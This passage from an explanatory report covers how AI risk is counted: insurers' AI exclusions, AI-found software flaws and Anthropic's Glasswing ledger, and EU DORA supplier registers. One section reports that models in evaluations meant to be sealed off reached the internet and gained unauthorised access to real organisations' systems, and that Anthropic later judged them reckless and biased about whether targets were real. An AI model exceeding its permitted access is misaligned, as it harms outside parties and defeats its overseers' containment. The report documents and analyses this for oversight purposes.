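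The only comparison within a single company is much less encouraging. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about an eighth. The study suggests that better detection may have hidden a larger improvement, which is possible, but the figures would also fit a product that had barely become safer.

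Even if incidents per use did fall by 80%, expected losses per use would have risen if the average incident had become more than five times as costly. The study points to signs that the worst incidents are getting worse. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour the discount. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that false claims in its AI search results had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits, each of which could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, according to the study.

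These cases are good evidence that AI can now cause large insured losses, but weaker evidence that a typical incident has become more severe. The sums are mostly claims or forecasts, and the largest loss would tend to grow with use even if each use were no more dangerous, because more uses create more chances for an extreme loss. The study also cites experiments in which models' abilities improved faster than their reliability, which supports its concern more directly.

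### Policies that leave AI out

As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent coverage", meaning policies that cover AI losses without mentioning them. An insurer that records a claim over a chatbot's bad advice as professional negligence cannot easily see how its AI claims are growing. It therefore lacks the table of that growth it needs to estimate how many claims have yet to be reported.

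Insurers have responded by asking US state regulators to let them exclude AI from coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, filed optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Insurers including WR Berkley and Cincinnati Financial filed their own. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, regulators had approved more than 80% of such forms by mid-2026. Some insurers sell separate AI policies, with limits of up to $50 million.

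Excluding AI from a policy changes which losses the insurer counts but doesn't prevent any harm. If AI caused 50 of an insurer's 500 liability claims and its new policies excluded AI, its claims could fall by 10% while its customers suffered the same losses. An insurer that excluded AI in 2026 could also still owe money under older policies for harm its customers' AI systems did in 2024, just as insurers had to pay asbestos claims on policies they had sold decades earlier.

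Exclusions can also be difficult to apply. If a policy covers a company's own mistakes but not failures of the underlying model, it may be impossible to work out which one produced a wrong answer without detailed logs. The number of losses can depend on the policy's wording too. After the attacks on the World Trade Center, billions of dollars depended on whether two planes hitting two towers counted as one event or two. Insurers could have the same argument over a thousand similar errors from one bad dataset.

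The study proposes that regulators require insurers to report how many policies explicitly cover AI, along with premiums and losses. These reports would give a count of insured AI exposure at a given date, but would leave out silent coverage and customers with no cover.

### Incidents that took months to find

Anthropic's 2026 search of its old test records is an example of late discovery by an AI developer. Anthropic tests its models on simulated cyberattacks to find out what they can do. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached another company's systems. Anthropic began checking its own records two days later.

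Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, involving six of the runs. In each incident, a model in a test meant to be sealed off from the internet was connected to it by mistake and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Although the earliest incident dated from April, a count in early July would have been zero. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the incidents either, so no complaint from them would have corrected the count.

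In August, 21 members of Congress joined a demand for more information, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026). Anthropic's reply did not satisfy Casar, who asked again in a September 2 letter which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been only three incidents (Casar, 2026).

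A week later Anthropic disclosed another incident, from January, which brought the known total to four. Its first search had missed a set of records from tests with internet access, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. Anthropic also changed its view of the original three incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developer intends. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. An accountant would record the fourth incident as a late claim and the harsher view of the first three as a revaluation.

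Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is useful evidence that few incidents remain undiscovered, but it is limited. A search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about one time in 20, and unknown incidents may be harder to recognise than known ones.

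The wider search also makes any incident rate look lower. Six affected runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The fourth incident brought the number of affected runs to seven, and seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, although the models had not changed. Most of the additional records probably came from work in which such an incident was unlikely.

Casar had also asked how many times in the past year a model in use inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container, the sealed environment meant to confine it. A search that reports only incidents of similar or greater severity does not answer that, because it leaves out smaller breaches. METR's investigation may find some of them. Anthropic agreed to give METR eight weeks, with the option of more, and access to records from outside the period of the known incidents.

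## Software flaws found by AI and not yet fixed

Anthropic searched its test records for past breaches, but security researchers also list dangers that may not have hurt anyone yet. A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, for example to read private data or shut down a service, and it remains until somebody fixes it. These flaws are probably the easiest part of the exposure stock to count, because most publicly known ones have a numbered entry, called a CVE record, in a shared international catalogue.

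Most of these flaws are in ordinary software such as web browsers and databases. They matter to AI risk because AI models can now find them in large numbers, and attackers can use such models too. Other flaws are in software that companies install to use AI. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes flaws in programs built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. The security firm Alt Security had publicly identified five flaws, all of which had fixes, so a count of public flaws alone would show none unfixed. But the firm had privately reported dozens more, and many of those were still waiting for a fix.

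### More than 100,000 records in a year

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records published in 2026 by November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said that AI-assisted searching was behind "a majority of what we're seeing", though this is an expert's judgement, not a measurement. Some of the rise comes from old flaws, which GitHub and VulnCheck itself have been adding to the records, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*.

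The 100,000 figure counts new flaws over a period, not the number still open, and many of those flaws already had a fix. Microsoft's October update came with 1,415 advisories, compared with about 100 per month before June, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). Customers who installed that update fixed those flaws on their machines the same day.

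Attackers use only a small share of recorded flaws, which VulnCheck puts at a steady 1.4% or so. If the total doubled, that share would mean roughly 1,400 exploited flaws instead of 700. Other counts rose more slowly. Hinton reports that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws grew by 37% while published flaws grew by 105%. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025. These lists have different entry rules, so their totals are not comparable, but exploitation does not appear to be growing faster than discovery in any of them. Attackers have had less time to exploit the newest flaws, so the 2026 figures may still rise.

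### From a candidate to an installed fix

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on what happens to software flaws after AI models find them. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws. Anthropic also uses its models to look for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain.

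The model first flags a candidate. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, rates its severity and writes a report, which goes privately to the people who maintain the software. They may reply, write a fix (a patch) and release it. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the patch. On November 2, Anthropic (2026) listed these totals on its public dashboard:

| Stage | Findings |
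|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The number of unfixed flaws depends on whether one counts candidates, reported flaws, or flaws that maintainers have acknowledged. The counts without a patch were 37,337 candidates, 4,458 reported flaws, and at least 3,006 acknowledged flaws. The largest number includes false alarms, but it is the only one that includes flaws the maintainers have not heard about.

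Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside check, so the stages do not form a simple sequence. The other 1,862 came through the review firms, which had confirmed more than three times as many findings. Maintainers already knew about some of the confirmed findings that went unreported, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has lacked the capacity to report many others.

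The dashboard does not track how many users have installed a patch. If a flawed image-reading library is part of 300 apps with 1,000 users each, 300,000 copies need updating, but the library counts as patched the day its maintainers release the fix. Anthropic notes that a patch may not be widely installed, and the problem is worse for open-weight models, which their developers cannot recall.

### The Glasswing ledger and its critics

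Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of individual flaws. Each entry starts with a hash, a string of characters computed from the flaw's details. The hash doesn't reveal those details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Under the rules in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a hash stays in the ledger permanently, even if Anthropic later withdraws the finding.

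On November 2 the ledger had 7,349 entries, which Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down as follows:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

The breakdown comes from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidate flaws between early September and November 2, while the number marked fixed rose by only 15. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 vulnerabilities with CVE records that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic.

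The criticism about fixes is too harsh. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the dashboard's 629 counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, while the 217 counts only ledger entries marked "fixed". *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 patches in early September. By that measure, maintainers fixed another 208 flaws over the next two months, while the ledger's count rose by 15.

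The ledger's status column is probably out of date. Anthropic waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, but this cannot explain the whole gap between the two figures. All 421 of the earlier patches were more than 45 days old by November 2, and the ledger still showed only 217 fixes. VulnCheck's tally is further evidence, since it found twice as many CVE records credited to Anthropic as the ledger has fixes.

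The percentage fixed depends even more on the choice of denominator. The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all candidates, while the 629 patches are 12% of the flaws that maintainers have heard about. The lower percentage is a poor measure of how quickly maintainers work, because they cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them.

VulnCheck also misreads the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws first. Anthropic counts findings as duplicates only when two of its own turn out to be the same flaw. In the September analysis, Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence for VulnCheck's underlying worry.

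VulnCheck's argument about the burden on maintainers is stronger. Anthropic says that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, but outside firms have reviewed only 17% of the candidates. The figure also counts flaws that maintainers already knew about or do not intend to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. The other nine were still awaiting a decision. VulnCheck links these reports to OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that sends unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them. If the reports did come from OSS Scanner, they are not evidence for or against the 94.2% figure, which covers only reviewed findings, but someone at curl still had to read them.

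Anthropic blames the slow pace mainly on human review. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The ledger also leaves out flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and advertises its products alongside its analysis.

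Neither side's figures are fully up to date. The Next Web reported in July that the ledger had not grown since it opened in May with 1,611 entries. Anthropic has since updated it in large batches. The November update lowered the total number of reports below October's because Anthropic had found duplicates. Anthropic published this reason, much as the US Department of Education does when it re-estimates its loans. The November 2 totals were still the latest in use on November 30, when EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) cited them.

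### Faster repair and a larger backlog

A simple rule, known as Little's law, connects the speed of repair with the number of open flaws:

backlog = arrival rate × average time unfixed

If researchers report 100 flaws a week and each takes ten weeks to fix, the open flaws are those reported in the past ten weeks, or 1,000 in total. If reports then rise to 300 a week and maintainers cut the repair time to five weeks, the number of open flaws settles at 1,500. That is 50% more than before, even though maintainers fix each flaw in half the time.

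The rule applies when maintainers close flaws as fast as new ones arrive. The average also has to include flaws that never get fixed. These are easy to overlook because a team can only measure repair times for flaws it has repaired. Suppose 100 flaws arrive each week, and maintainers fix 90 of them after five weeks and ignore the other ten. Their measured repair time is five weeks, which suggests a backlog of 500. After two years, the real backlog is about 1,490 and growing by ten a week.

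Glasswing's open-source backlog is far from steady. The security site Openwall (2026) preserved the dashboard's totals for May, which can be set against those for November:

| | Reported | Patched | Still open | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 | 6% |
| November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 | 12% |

The number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, even though the share with one doubled. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic added an average of about 149 reports a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. If they fixed flaws in an average of 30 days and reports kept arriving at the same rate, the backlog would settle at about 640.

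Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time before the company makes a flaw public from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, starting in January 2027, and to 45 for the rest. Anthropic reasons that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so secrecy protects users for less time than it used to. That seems right, but if maintainers miss the deadline, the flaw will be public and unfixed. Anthropic will negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

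### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

A flaw exists once a programmer writes it, but it is added to the known backlog only when somebody finds it. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, of which 50 are known. If an AI search finds another 400 and maintainers fix 250 of the known flaws, the known backlog rises from 50 to 200, while the total falls from 1,000 to 750.

Nobody can count unknown flaws directly, but two separate searches of the same program can give an estimate. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. With software, the marked fish are the flaws that the first search found:

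estimated total = (found by search A × found by search B) ÷ found by both

If the first search finds 50 flaws and the second finds 40, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 50 × 40 ÷ 10, or 200. This assumes that the second search, which found a fifth of the first search's flaws, also found a fifth of all the flaws in the program. The two searches found 80 different flaws between them, so about 120 remain undiscovered.

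This estimate is rough even under ideal conditions, because it depends on an overlap of only ten. A standard correction for small samples lowers it to 189, with a 95% range of about 110 to 270.

The method also assumes that finding a flaw in one search makes it no more or less likely to turn up in the other. Two AI models with similar training could easily break that assumption by tending to find the same flaws. If the program has 200 flaws that current models can recognise and 800 that they cannot, the calculation still gives 200, because it estimates only the flaws the models can find. When two teams divide up the code, their findings overlap less and the estimate is too high. If they share only two findings instead of ten, the estimate rises from 200 to 1,000 for the same program.

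Repairs between the searches also make the estimate too high. Suppose maintainers fix 25 of the first 50 flaws before the second search begins, leaving 175 in the software. If the second search finds a fifth of those, it will find 35, including five that the first search also found. The estimate would be 350, twice the true number. Missing a match between two reports of the same flaw also raises the estimate, and Anthropic needed months to spot many of its own duplicates.

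Anthropic says that different finders are increasingly discovering the same flaws. In one example from VulnCheck, the company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. More overlap might mean that researchers are running out of flaws to find, but it might equally mean that they are all using similar models. A useful estimate of how many flaws remain would need at least two different kinds of search on the same version of the same program, with a complete list of the flaws each search found.

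### When a higher count means less risk

A surge in discovered flaws can be good news, because a flaw has to be found before it can be fixed. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC, makes this argument and adds that researchers are now examining many open-source projects they used to ignore. With AI's help, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws for a single release of its Firefox browser. The fixes left the browser with fewer flaws, even though the discoveries added to that year's total.

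If AI is mostly clearing out old flaws, the surge should eventually fade. Researchers at Cisco Talos, a security unit of the networking company Cisco, expect it to level off once AI has worked through existing code. In *Significant raise of reports*, an online discussion among programmers, rgmoore (2026) agreed with another commenter's hunch that people were reporting flaws faster than they were writing them. But rgmoore added that programmers must check new code just as thoroughly before releasing it, or they would keep adding flaws for the next search to find.

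Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. Greig reports that Google's researchers attributed the growth in attacks mainly to quick exploitation of high-risk flaws, not to a surge in flaws unknown to vendors. The average time attackers took to exploit a flaw fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026, according to a Recorded Future adviser quoted by Carrier Management (2026). A company that updates its systems once a month is therefore more exposed in the weeks after a flaw becomes public than it was before anyone knew about it. Discovery has probably made Firefox users safer, since browsers mostly update themselves, but it may have made organisations that seldom update their old systems less safe, at least for a while.

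### Making the backlog look smaller

If regulators judged a software company by its number of open flaws, the company could reduce that number without fixing anything. Closing 300 of 1,000 open reports as "won't fix" would cut the backlog to 700 but leave the software unchanged. Some of these closures are reasonable, because the flaw may be in code that no attacker can reach. Readers can judge them only if the company gives the number closed for each reason, as Anthropic does by keeping fixed, duplicate and withdrawn entries separate.

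Severity ratings leave more room to influence the reported number of open flaws, since many organisations fix serious flaws first and may report only those. Garrity compared ratings for the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers know their software better but have a reason to prefer lower ratings, while Anthropic benefits if its model appears to find important flaws. Publishing both ratings, as the ledger does, seems better than choosing one.

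Overwork can change a count much as manipulation can. Since late October, the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as ordinary public bug reports, because it was receiving so many. This should shorten its private security queue, but a shorter queue will not mean that curl has fewer flaws.

The easiest way for a company to shrink its backlog of unfixed flaws is to stop looking for new ones. If it cancelled its AI searches, it would receive fewer reports, and the backlog would shrink as staff worked through the old ones. Readers could not tell this from the list of open flaws unless the company also published how much code it had searched, how recently and with which model. A company selling AI security tools has the opposite incentive, to search as widely as possible and advertise the number of candidate flaws.

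### The November outages

Pressure to shrink the backlog can cause harm, because a patch changes software that was working. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with flaws that Mythos had found. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Hendrix and Faler cite these outages as a sign that the rush to patch was breaking things.

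The evidence that patching caused the outages is strong only for the NSA. The US director of national intelligence attributed that outage to patching, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026). The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Large organisations also have outages in ordinary weeks, so a cluster of five may be partly coincidence.

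Hurried patching is still dangerous. If a bank has 1,000 patches to install and one in every 100 causes a fault when it isn't tested first, installing them all at once would cause about ten faults. If attackers use 1.4% of flaws, only about 14 of the patches are urgent, and the bank could install those immediately and test the others first. Cornelißen recommends ranking patches by risk in this way. Picking the right 14 is difficult because a flaw is listed as exploited only after attackers have used it on someone, and the bank may then have less than a day to patch it.

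An outage caused by a patch would not appear in a count of open flaws. If a bank installed all its outstanding patches and one of them stopped its payment system, its count would still fall to zero. Administrators who have been through such an outage may also wait longer before installing the next patch, which would leave more flaws open on their machines.

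## Registers of technology suppliers in European finance

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025, requires each financial firm in the European Union to keep a "register of information" about its contracts for information and communication technology (ICT), a category that covers most digital services, from cloud storage to a helpdesk. The register records the firm's dependence on suppliers. A list of open software flaws does not show who would be in trouble if a supplier failed. During Microsoft's outage in November 2026, a bank that had installed every available patch could still have lost services it needed.

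The register records a stock of contracts. A firm enters each contract with its start date and, if the contract ends early, adds the date and the reason. Supervisors can therefore work out how many contracts were added, how many ended and how many were in force on a given day. Lawmakers did not design the register for AI, but it is probably the closest thing in law to a balance of deployed dependencies.

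### What a bank has to file

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out a common form for the registers of technology suppliers kept by 21 kinds of firm, including banks, insurers, stock exchanges and crowdfunding platforms. A parent company can keep one register for its whole group. The form has 15 tables, linked by shared codes so that a supervisor can trace a contract to the supplier, the service and the function that the service supports.

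Suppose a bank pays a software company to screen card payments for fraud. It records the contract's yearly cost, names the function, and states how many hours the function can be down. It also decides whether the function is "critical or important". If it is, the bank must answer further questions, including these:

| Question | Permitted answers |
|---|---|
| How much does the function rely on the service? | Not significantly; low; material; full reliance |
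| How easily could another supplier take over? | Not substitutable; highly complex; medium complexity; easily |
| Could the bank do the work itself? | Easy; difficult; highly complex |
| Has the bank identified an alternative supplier? | Yes; no; not assessed |
| Does an exit plan exist? | Yes; no |
| When was the last audit? | A date |

A bank that considers a supplier hard to replace must also give the reason, which may be that there are few real alternatives, that moving the data and work is too difficult, or both.

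Each supplier's rank shows its place in the chain. The fraud-screening company is rank 1. If its product runs on another developer's AI model, that developer is rank 2, and the cloud company that hosts the model is rank 3. For critical or important functions, the bank must list every subcontractor whose failure would impair the service's security or continuity, but it can mostly leave out subcontractors for other functions. Banks identify companies by standard codes, so two banks that depend on the same model developer should enter the same code for it.

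The form makes some errors likely. Each bank writes its own definitions of ratings such as "easily substitutable", so one bank might use it for a supplier it could replace in a month and another for one that would take a year. The date December 31, 9999 can mean that a contract has no end date, that nobody has assessed a function, or that nobody has audited a service. A program that sorted services by latest audit, newest first, would put the unaudited ones at the top. The official instructions also contain mistakes. One requires firms to give a contract's cost in the currency shown in a column that holds the type of firm, and another makes an answer depend on a column that does not exist.

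Firms also differ in how they classify a model they bought and then modified. Some call it "third-party" and others call it "internally developed", according to the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). If ten banks adapted the same model and half chose each label, a count of third-party models would include only five of the ten adaptations.

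### The first 19 critical suppliers

Firms report their registers to their supervisors. Three EU bodies, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, then use the combined data to decide each year which suppliers are critical to the financial system. With the combined data, supervisors can find dependencies that no single firm could see. For example, they could find that 200 banks all pay the same small company to check customers' identities, and that its failure could stop all of them from opening accounts.

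The three European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical technology suppliers on November 18, 2025, after collecting the registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* reports that the authorities considered systemic relevance, substitutability, concentration and the scope of each supplier's services. The 19 suppliers on the list include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. The list also includes data centre operators and specialist financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

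Designation brings a supplier under direct EU oversight (Morgan Lewis, *DORA*, 2025). The list of designated suppliers includes some EU subsidiaries, and Clancy and Pielichata reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (2026) that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, according to První zprávy's *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?* (2026). Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reported that officials at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, indicated that they expected DORA oversight to reach specialist AI developers. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) linked this prospect to banks' growing dependence on such companies. The three EU supervisory authorities had already named external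 dependencies as a key vulnerability in their autumn risk update, according to the European Banking Authority's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026).

Supervisors count incidents as well, and their figures for suppliers' share of the trouble vary widely:

| Incidents counted | Share involving outside suppliers |
|---|---|
| Cyber incidents affecting euro area banks | About 20% |
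| ICT failures in the first annual DORA report | About 33% |
| Serious incidents reported in France | 60% |

*ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the lowest figure, and *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) gives the middle one. The French figure, which Denis Beau of the Banque de France gave at the Paris conference, also includes incidents connected only indirectly with a supplier, which probably explains part of the difference. All three figures count incidents over a period, so a supplier that thousands of firms rely on adds nothing to them until it fails.

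### Indicators for AI

A supervisor cannot simply search the DORA registers for AI, because firms choose from 19 types of service and none of them is AI. One bank might list the same fraud-screening product as "software as a service" that another lists as "data analysis". The Commission deliberately made the form technology-neutral, so it should outlast any particular technology, but a supervisor who wants to know about AI needs something more specific.

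The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, proposed a set of indicators in October 2025. To track adoption, regulators could keep inventories of what firms use AI for, broken down by activity, type of AI and importance. Where that is too difficult, they could use substitutes such as patent applications, job advertisements and research spending. The indicators for dependence on suppliers are closer to an exposure stock:

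| Aspect | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|
| Use of outside suppliers | Share of AI applications implemented by third parties; share of other bought-in software that relies on AI |
| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services and their suppliers |
| Concentration | Number of critical AI services that depend on one supplier, or on closely connected ones |
| Substitutability | Cost of switching and time needed; number of competing suppliers |
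| Systemic importance | Share of the sector's assets held by firms that use outside AI for critical operations |

Few regulators could fill in this table. The Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most collected some data on AI adoption, but fewer than half did so every year and none more often. Only a few tried to assess how critical AI services were, and they tended to rely on firms' own judgements. The Board found little evidence that anyone was studying substitutability in depth. Authorities also had trouble identifying AI-related events in general incident records and monitoring AI suppliers they do not regulate.

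The hardest thing to measure was whether firms with similar models would all buy or sell at once. The Financial Stability Board noted the lack of direct indicators, such as stress test results or a measure of how AI models interact. Outages offer a partial substitute. The Board cites a 2024 working paper that found an association between ChatGPT outages and changes in trading volume, price variation and the gap between buying and selling prices. If trading changes when a chatbot goes down, some investors presumably rely on it, whether or not their employers have listed it. But this method works only after an outage, and only for dependencies that affect market prices.

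The best public figures on AI suppliers come from surveys of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Third parties had implemented 17% of the AI uses that firms reported in 2022 and 33% in 2024. The three most-cited model suppliers accounted for 44% of the suppliers firms named, up from 18%. The three largest cloud suppliers had about three quarters of cloud use.

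The 44% is a share of answers and doesn't reflect how much work each model does, so a supplier whose model drafts a few emails can count as much as one whose model runs a call centre. The figures are also two years old, and reliance on outside models has probably grown since. Firms rated only about 16% of third-party AI uses as highly material, but they ranked dependence on critical suppliers second only to cybersecurity among AI risks to the financial system.

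### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share of a market and adding the results. This is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three suppliers provide 50%, 30% and 20% of the AI services that banks use, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. A single supplier would give 1, and three equal ones would give 0.33. The index is also the chance that two services picked at random (with repeats allowed) have the same supplier.

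Calculating the index requires every supplier's share, which the UK figures do not provide. With a combined 44% for the top three, the index could be about 0.06 if those three have equal shares and all the others are tiny, or 0.19 if one supplier has nearly the whole 44%.

Even a complete list of shares can understate dependence. Two of the three suppliers might be software companies that have built their products on the same developer's model. Their customers have different contracts, but a fault in the model would affect them all. Grouping the shares by model instead of by supplier gives a higher index:

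| Suppliers that share a model | Shares by model | Index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.38 |
| The 30% and 20% suppliers | 50%, 50% | 0.50 |
| The 50% and 20% suppliers | 70%, 30% | 0.58 |
| The 50% and 30% suppliers | 80%, 20% | 0.68 |
| All three | 100% | 1.00 |

Counting two suppliers that use the same model as one raises the index by 2ab, where a and b are their market shares, so the understatement is worst when both shares are large. If the 50% and 30% suppliers use the same model, one fault could disrupt 80% of services, although no supplier has more than half the market. A bank that used one as a backup for the other would lose both. Similar clustering can leave an insurer facing claims on many policies at once.

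Products that share a model can still fail separately. One software company's servers can break down without affecting its rival's customers, and two products may run on different versions of the model. Calculating a separate index for each layer of the supply chain therefore makes sense. The Financial Stability Board distinguishes chips, computing infrastructure, training data, models and applications, and considers the market for chips the most concentrated. The same banks could have an index of 0.38 for applications, 0.68 for models and close to 1 for chips.

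DORA's subcontractor ranks make such a calculation possible in principle. For critical functions, a supervisor could look for model developers that appear at rank 2 behind several software companies. For other functions, the chain usually stops at rank 1, so the supervisor could calculate only the lower figure.

The supervisor would also have to decide what the shares measure. Spending is a poor guide to dependence, although it would be easy to use because the registers contain each contract's yearly cost. A bank might pay €5 million a year to rent laptops and €50,000 for the AI model that approves its card payments. If the shares were based on spending, the laptops would count 100 times as much as the model.

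### Dependencies that stay out of the register

A supplier can add AI to software that a bank already uses without any change to the bank's register. For example, a supplier might add an AI assistant in an update to customer-records software that a bank has paid for since 2021, without changing the contract, price or type of service. The model's developer would be a new subcontractor, but the bank would have to list it only if the assistant helped support a critical function and the supplier told the bank about the developer.

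AI can also reach a bank through a supplier that does not sell technology. If a bank hires a debt-collection agency that uses an AI system to make its calls, DORA's register would normally leave the agency out because the bank is not buying an ICT service. The European Banking Authority issued guidelines for suppliers of non-ICT services in September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). These guidelines may cover part of the gap.

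The register is built from contracts, so it misses AI that staff use on their own initiative. A loan officer who pastes applications into a free chatbot may come to depend on it even though the bank has signed nothing. The Financial Stability Board points out that pre-trained models often involve no formal contract. A bank that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines has no supplier that could cut it off. But a flaw in the model would affect every bank that had downloaded it, and the banks' registers would not show which ones had.

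The answer about exit plans is weak evidence even when it is accurate. A bank that rehearsed its plan last month and one that copied a plan from a template three years ago would both answer "yes". Firms must give the date of their last audit of a supplier, but the form has no field for the date they last tested an exit plan. Removing a model may also be much harder than the plan assumes.

Firms also decide for themselves which functions are critical or important. A bank that classifies a function as neither avoids the questions about exit plans, audits and substitutability, avoids most of the work of tracing subcontractors, and is less likely to attract supervisors' interest. This gives banks a reason to understate importance, although it is not evidence that they do. Even accurate classifications could leave large gaps in the registers. "Highly material" in the UK survey is not the same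 test as "critical or important" under DORA, but if EU firms classified a similar 16% of their third-party AI as critical or important, the registers would omit most of the subcontractors behind the other 84%.

Supervisors can check some of these classifications by comparing firms. If 50 similar banks use the same product for the same licensed activity and 45 of them call the function critical, the other five should have to explain why they did not. This check fails if all 50 chose the convenient answer.

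### Whether the filing is worth the effort

Filing can be laborious. A bank needs a separate row for each combination of service, function, subsidiary that uses the service, and country where the data is stored. One contract for three services, each supporting four functions in five subsidiaries with data in two countries, could take 3 × 4 × 5 × 2, or 120 rows. The bank also has to persuade its suppliers to name their own suppliers.

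The registers are much more likely than a survey of firms' top three suppliers to find a specialist company that ranks tenth at every bank. That justifies the work better than the best-known names on the list of 19 do, because banks' dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft was already well known, and UK regulators measured the dominance of the three largest cloud suppliers with a survey. The registers could also be valuable during an outage, because supervisors could look up which firms use the failed supplier, for what, and how many hours each can manage without it. They seem worth the cost for critical functions but probably not for a small insurer's marketing software, which is a fair reason for the lighter rules on other functions.

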